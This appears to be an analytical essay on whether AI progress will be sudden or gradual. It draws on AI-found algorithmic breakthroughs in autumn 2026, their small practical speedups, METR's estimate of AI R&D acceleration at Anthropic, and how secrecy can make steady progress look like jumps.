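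Even if general AI needs a new method, that doesn't make a sudden jump likely or mean that general AI is far off. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* discusses how new the method would have to be and lists the main steps towards current language models: neural networks in the 1950s, networks with several layers in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and step-by-step reasoning in 2024. If general AI needs a change on the scale of the last two, it could be a few years away, and the transition could look much like the earlier ones. If it shares only the basic idea of a neural network with language models, most of the recent work on language models may be of little help.

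The results of autumn 2026 count against part of Byrnes's argument. In 2025 he wrote that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text, which gives them a natural ceiling at existing human knowledge. A commenter on his post complained that OpenAI's o3 model gave a faulty proof more than 95% of the time when asked to prove anything nontrivial. Little more than a year later, language models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and found the exact exponent of matrix multiplication. Neither result was in any human text, so the ceiling Byrnes described doesn't exist, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

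His prediction about long projects is harder to judge. He doesn't expect language models ever to found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. In a July 2026 note, he also defended his claim that a brain-like AI would need little further research. Developers often describe progress in language models as a long series of improvements that add up to several orders of magnitude. Byrnes finds this description somewhat misleading. Where it is true, he thinks it reflects these models' dependence on data and computation, which a brain-like AI wouldn't share.

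One proposed test for the ability that Byrnes thinks is missing is to train a large model on everything except a deep subject, such as general relativity, and see whether it can work out the subject for itself. Removing every trace of general relativity from the training data would be difficult, and a full-size training run is expensive. Success would be strong evidence that language models don't need a new core algorithm to form new concepts. A failure would be harder to interpret, since physicists didn't find the theory until 1915.

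## When AI systems find the algorithms themselves

Arguments about a missing insight usually assume that people have to find it. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics and computer science, including several about core subroutines. Using AI to search for algorithms could make breakthroughs more frequent, larger, or quicker to reach working programs. Breakthroughs have clearly become more frequent, but so far the most famous results haven't made any known program faster. AI developers are progressing faster, apparently for other reasons.

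### How often breakthroughs come

The largest batch came on October 6, when OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had tried its model on about 4,000 problems. The papers completely solve 63% of the 372 and solve special cases of another 27%, so the model completely solved about 6% of the problems it tried. The computation for each result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. If each failed attempt cost as much, the total cost per result was about eleven times that, which is still cheap for a problem that had occupied researchers for decades.

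In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than in the 34 years from 1992 to 2025. The annual rate rose at least 68-fold, from less than one to 64. About a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, slightly less than the share among human results over the past decade.

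Sherry and Thompson's history gives a rough baseline for how often core subroutines improve. Their 113 algorithm families have averaged 1.44 improvements each since the 1940s, or about two a year in total. In seven weeks of autumn 2026, AI systems improved the best known growth rate for at least seven well-known problems: matrix multiplication, whole-number multiplication, the Fourier transform, 3SUM, shortest paths, 3-SAT and minimum spanning trees (the cheapest way to link all the points in a network). That is about 50 a year. The comparison is loose because the two lists of problems differ and one algorithm produced both the 3SUM and shortest-paths results, but the choice of problems can't explain so large an increase.

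Counts of famous problems can mislead in both directions. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* warns that people may remember an old conjecture partly because someone solved it, and that notable conjectures may be unusually hard. Companies also tend to announce successes but not failures, which Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call "a numerator without a denominator". In August 2026 the pair gave five models $300 of computation for each of 68 open problems from a collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and the others solved none. The test took place before the October release, and one of the authors had picked the problems for their interest and difficulty.

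### A backlog of nearly finished ideas

Part of the increase may come from ideas that people had almost finished. Vassilevska Williams, who wrote up the 3SUM proof with Josh Alman, says Claude used an approach her group had tried and abandoned.

In 2019 other researchers published conjectures about the speed of certain matrix calculations. Vassilevska Williams was convinced they were false and worked out a way to refute them that required a suitable tensor, here a small multiplication scheme that an algorithm can use repeatedly. She tried the one behind the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm, and her student Shyan Akmal tried a few others, but none worked. Akmal wrote up the attempts, and nobody had touched his notes since March 2023. Claude's proof made the approach work using a tensor from a 1982 paper by Coppersmith.

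After seeing the proof, she gave two publicly available Claude models the notes, the 1982 paper and the paper with the conjectures. Fable 5.1 refuted the conjectures in about 20 minutes and Opus 5.5 in 27. In a second prompt, she asked them for a faster way to find triangles in a certain kind of network, which they found in about 31 and 45 minutes, respectively. The known reductions then gave faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths. She concluded that her group had been about one "Claude-hour" away from the result. When she left out the notes, neither model succeeded in three tries.

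The test shows that the notes mattered, but she designed it knowing the answer. She chose the right 1982 paper from everything published on fast matrix multiplication, told the models to use one of its two tensors, and in the second prompt named the exact problem to solve next. In 2023, her group might have needed many more prompts or asked the wrong question. The notes were unpublished, so Anthropic's internal model presumably came up with the approach without them, which the public models couldn't do.

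If many fields have such notes, the first capable model would produce a burst of results that later models can't repeat. Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas that each need one more hour of AI work, and researchers add 50 a year. AI could finish all 1,000 in the first year, then only 50 a year. The rate in late 2026 would then be much higher than the long-run rate. But new theorems also lead to further ones. Four other papers in OpenAI's October release cited one of its results, on where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. The models are also improving, so they can finish less developed ideas in an hour.

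A backlog of neglected ideas could cause a jump in AI too. CPLEX became ten times faster in 1998 because one team put many such ideas into a single release. Thirty independent gains of 8% multiply to a tenfold gain, and an AI system could quickly search decades of papers for that many. The real total would be smaller because gains overlap, as Gundlach and colleagues found for language models.

### How large the gains are

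Multiplying whole numbers is the clearest example of a theoretical breakthrough with almost no effect on running time. The schoolbook method multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which takes about n² steps for n digits. Faster methods treat the digits as lists. For 1234 × 5678, adding up the products of digits that belong in the same column gives

5, 16, 34, 60, 61, 52, 32

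Carrying the tens from right to left turns this list into 7,006,652. For long numbers, a program computes the list much faster with Fourier transforms. It transforms both lists of digits, multiplies the results position by position, and transforms the products back.

In 2019 David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven showed how to multiply two n-digit numbers in about n log n steps, which Schönhage and Strassen had conjectured in 1971 to be the best possible. OpenAI's October paper refuted the conjecture by lowering the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to 1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵. For numbers with a billion binary digits, that reduces the work by between five and six parts in 10⁵⁵.

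Others immediately began improving the bound. Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, lists these results. The last column compares the best bound on October 12 with the best one before AI, assuming equal constant factors.

| Problem | Steps before | First AI result | By October 12 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-number multiplication | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 1.6 × 10⁻⁵⁵) | n (log n)^(1 − 0.0016) | 1.005 for a billion binary digits |
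| Fourier transform | n log n | n (log n)^(1 − 10⁻¹³) | n (log n)^(1 − 0.001) | 1.003 for a million measurements |
| 3SUM | n² | n^1.9992 | n^1.962 | 1.7 for a million numbers |
| Matrix multiplication | n^2.371 | n^2.25 | n^2.25 | 2.7 for 4,096 rows |

*Conditional κ = 0.00300105 (+4.105e-5 over #4440)*, a contribution by 1337isnot1337 to a public project on whole-number multiplication, had raised the saving in the exponent to 0.0030 by October 22. In sixteen days, the saving had grown to about 10⁵² times its original size. Multiplying billion-digit numbers would take only 1% fewer steps, and a twofold speedup would require numbers with about 2^(10¹⁰⁰) digits, yet anyone who tracked only the saving in the exponent would record one of the largest discontinuities in history.

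Nobody has reported a faster program from any of the tracked results. In October, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results. He expects some eventually, once people or AI systems understand the new ideas well enough to apply them elsewhere. Progress on 3SUM gives this some support. In less than a week, the theoretical speedup for a million numbers rose from 1% to 70%, though unknown constant factors could still cancel it.

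Some results could offer little speedup even in theory. In November Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published an algorithm for minimum spanning trees that takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the network. They credit AI with its main ideas, and Aaronson says the question was a huge open problem for decades. But the best earlier method was slower only by a factor that grows with the network and stays below five for any network that could exist. Other results rule out speedups. OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, for example, implies that for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a slightly better approximation than current methods do, unless P = NP.

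Cryptography is the most likely exception. According to *What AI math is like* (2026), most but not all of the new algorithms are galactic, and there are rumors of an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography that takes about n^(1/3) steps, where n is the number of possible keys. The best known attack on an ordinary computer takes about √n. For a common key size, n is about 2²⁵⁶, so the work would fall from 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2⁸⁵. That is about seven trillion times fewer steps, which would make an attack possible but extremely expensive. The attack would matter a great deal for security, but it wouldn't make AI systems better at other tasks.

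The choice of problems probably explains much of this pattern. Theorists' open problems are mostly about growth rates, so a model that solves them improves growth rates, regardless of the constant factors. Google DeepMind scored AlphaEvolve on how fast its code ran, and it cut Gemini's training time by 1%, a gain that is minor by a theorist's standards but useful to Google.

### How quickly gains reach AI systems

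Interior-point methods took about seven years to reach good, widely available software, and cutting planes took up to 44. An AI company can adopt a better training method much faster, because the same people can find it, test it and use it in the next model.

The best evidence on the current pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the findings, noting that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Most of the tasks have clear answers, so progress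 on messier work may be slower.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. It tentatively estimates that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output. Cotra (2026), who is employed by METR but took no part in its assessment, works backwards from METR's figure in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Suppose larger training runs normally supply 40% of progress and better methods supply the other 60%. If training runs grow no faster than before, methods must supply 160% of the old total to double it, or about 2.7 times as much as before. Finding methods takes both labor and experiments. If the two matter equally and the computation for experiments stays on its old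 path, labor has to rise by the square of 2.7, or about sevenfold. Good ideas also run out sooner when people find them faster, so Cotra's very uncertain guess for October is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that experiments probably didn't stay on their old path. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more computation to test them. METR ruled out the computation for training the final models, which is a separate budget. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in methods is proportional to

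labor^0.55 × computation for experiments^0.45

If both inputs grow by the same factor, labor accounts for 55% of the acceleration. Multiplying that by METR's 80% gives 44%, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half. But if the company bought the extra computation because AI had made it useful, AI was still an indirect cause. The dispute matters mostly because a limit on computation for experiments would slow progress more if Tadepalli is right.

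Outside AI companies, the number of discoveries seems to be growing faster than their effects. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) finds that records of software flaws have grown much faster than records of flaws that attackers have exploited. The growth is also generally smaller for more severe flaws. In some areas of mathematics, the number of new papers has doubled in under a year, but the value of the additional work is hard to judge.

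### Many small gains or one large one

A faster pace doesn't by itself imply jumps. Suppose better methods normally bring threefold progress a year, from about 100 independent gains of 1.1% each. If the gains arrive at random times, the number in a year typically varies by √100, or 10. Most years would then bring between 2.7-fold and 3.3-fold progress, and each gain would be too small to notice.

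Now suppose that one of the 100 is a twofold gain, which arrives once a year on average, and that the other 99 together bring 1.5-fold. The average is still threefold, but a year without the big gain brings only 1.5-fold and a year with two brings sixfold. In general, if g is the logarithm of each expected gain, the typical variation in a year's progress, as a share of the average, is

√(sum of g²) / (sum of g)

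This is 10% for the equal gains and 63% for the mixture. The sum is smooth unless a few gains dominate it.

If AI doubles the number of small gains without changing their size, progress rises from threefold to ninefold a year and the variation falls to 7%. AI could therefore make progress both faster and smoother. A gain would also have to be larger to count as a discontinuity, because a tenfold gain equals 2.1 years of progress at threefold a year but only about one year at ninefold.

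The gains may not be fully independent or similar in size, as assumed. One better research model speeds up the search for all of them. This would steepen the trend, which could change quickly if each new model makes the next one arrive sooner. Gains also vary in size, even in work that looks incremental. In the whole-number multiplication project, the saving in the exponent rose by 0.0014 between contributions 569 and 4,441. Contribution 4,441 alone added 0.00004, more than a hundred times the average. More searching should also find rare large gains more often, even if they remain a small share of the total.

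Cotra describes Anthropic's progress as a series of separate "compute multipliers", each harder to find than the last. That fits many gains better than a single breakthrough. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

### Gains that stay inside one company

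Secrecy can make gradual progress look sudden. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that progress in Anthropic's public models alone could look like a single step up at Claude Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. With the unreleased models included, the series looks like a steady acceleration. OpenAI's October release is a smaller example. The papers are dated from September 23 onward, so OpenAI's staff saw the results over about two weeks, while everyone else saw 372 in one day.

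How far a secret puts its owner ahead of trend depends on both the delay and the speed of progress in the meantime. If a company keeps its work hidden for d years and progresses s times as fast as the public trend, its release will be

(s − 1) · d

years ahead of that trend. With s = 1 the result is zero. Outsiders see progress arrive in steps, but each step only brings them back to the trend. At METR's twofold pace, hiding a year of work puts the company one year ahead, although on the day of the release the public gets two years' worth of ordinary progress at once. Reaching the ten-year mark for a moderate discontinuity would take ten years of secrecy at that pace, or one year at eleven times the usual pace.

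Rivals may also make the same discovery. Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day and announced their 3-SAT algorithms a day apart, so neither company could have kept those results to itself for long. But both problems were famous, and both companies knew what to look for. A training method that no other company has thought to try could stay secret for longer, especially if the models that use it are never released.
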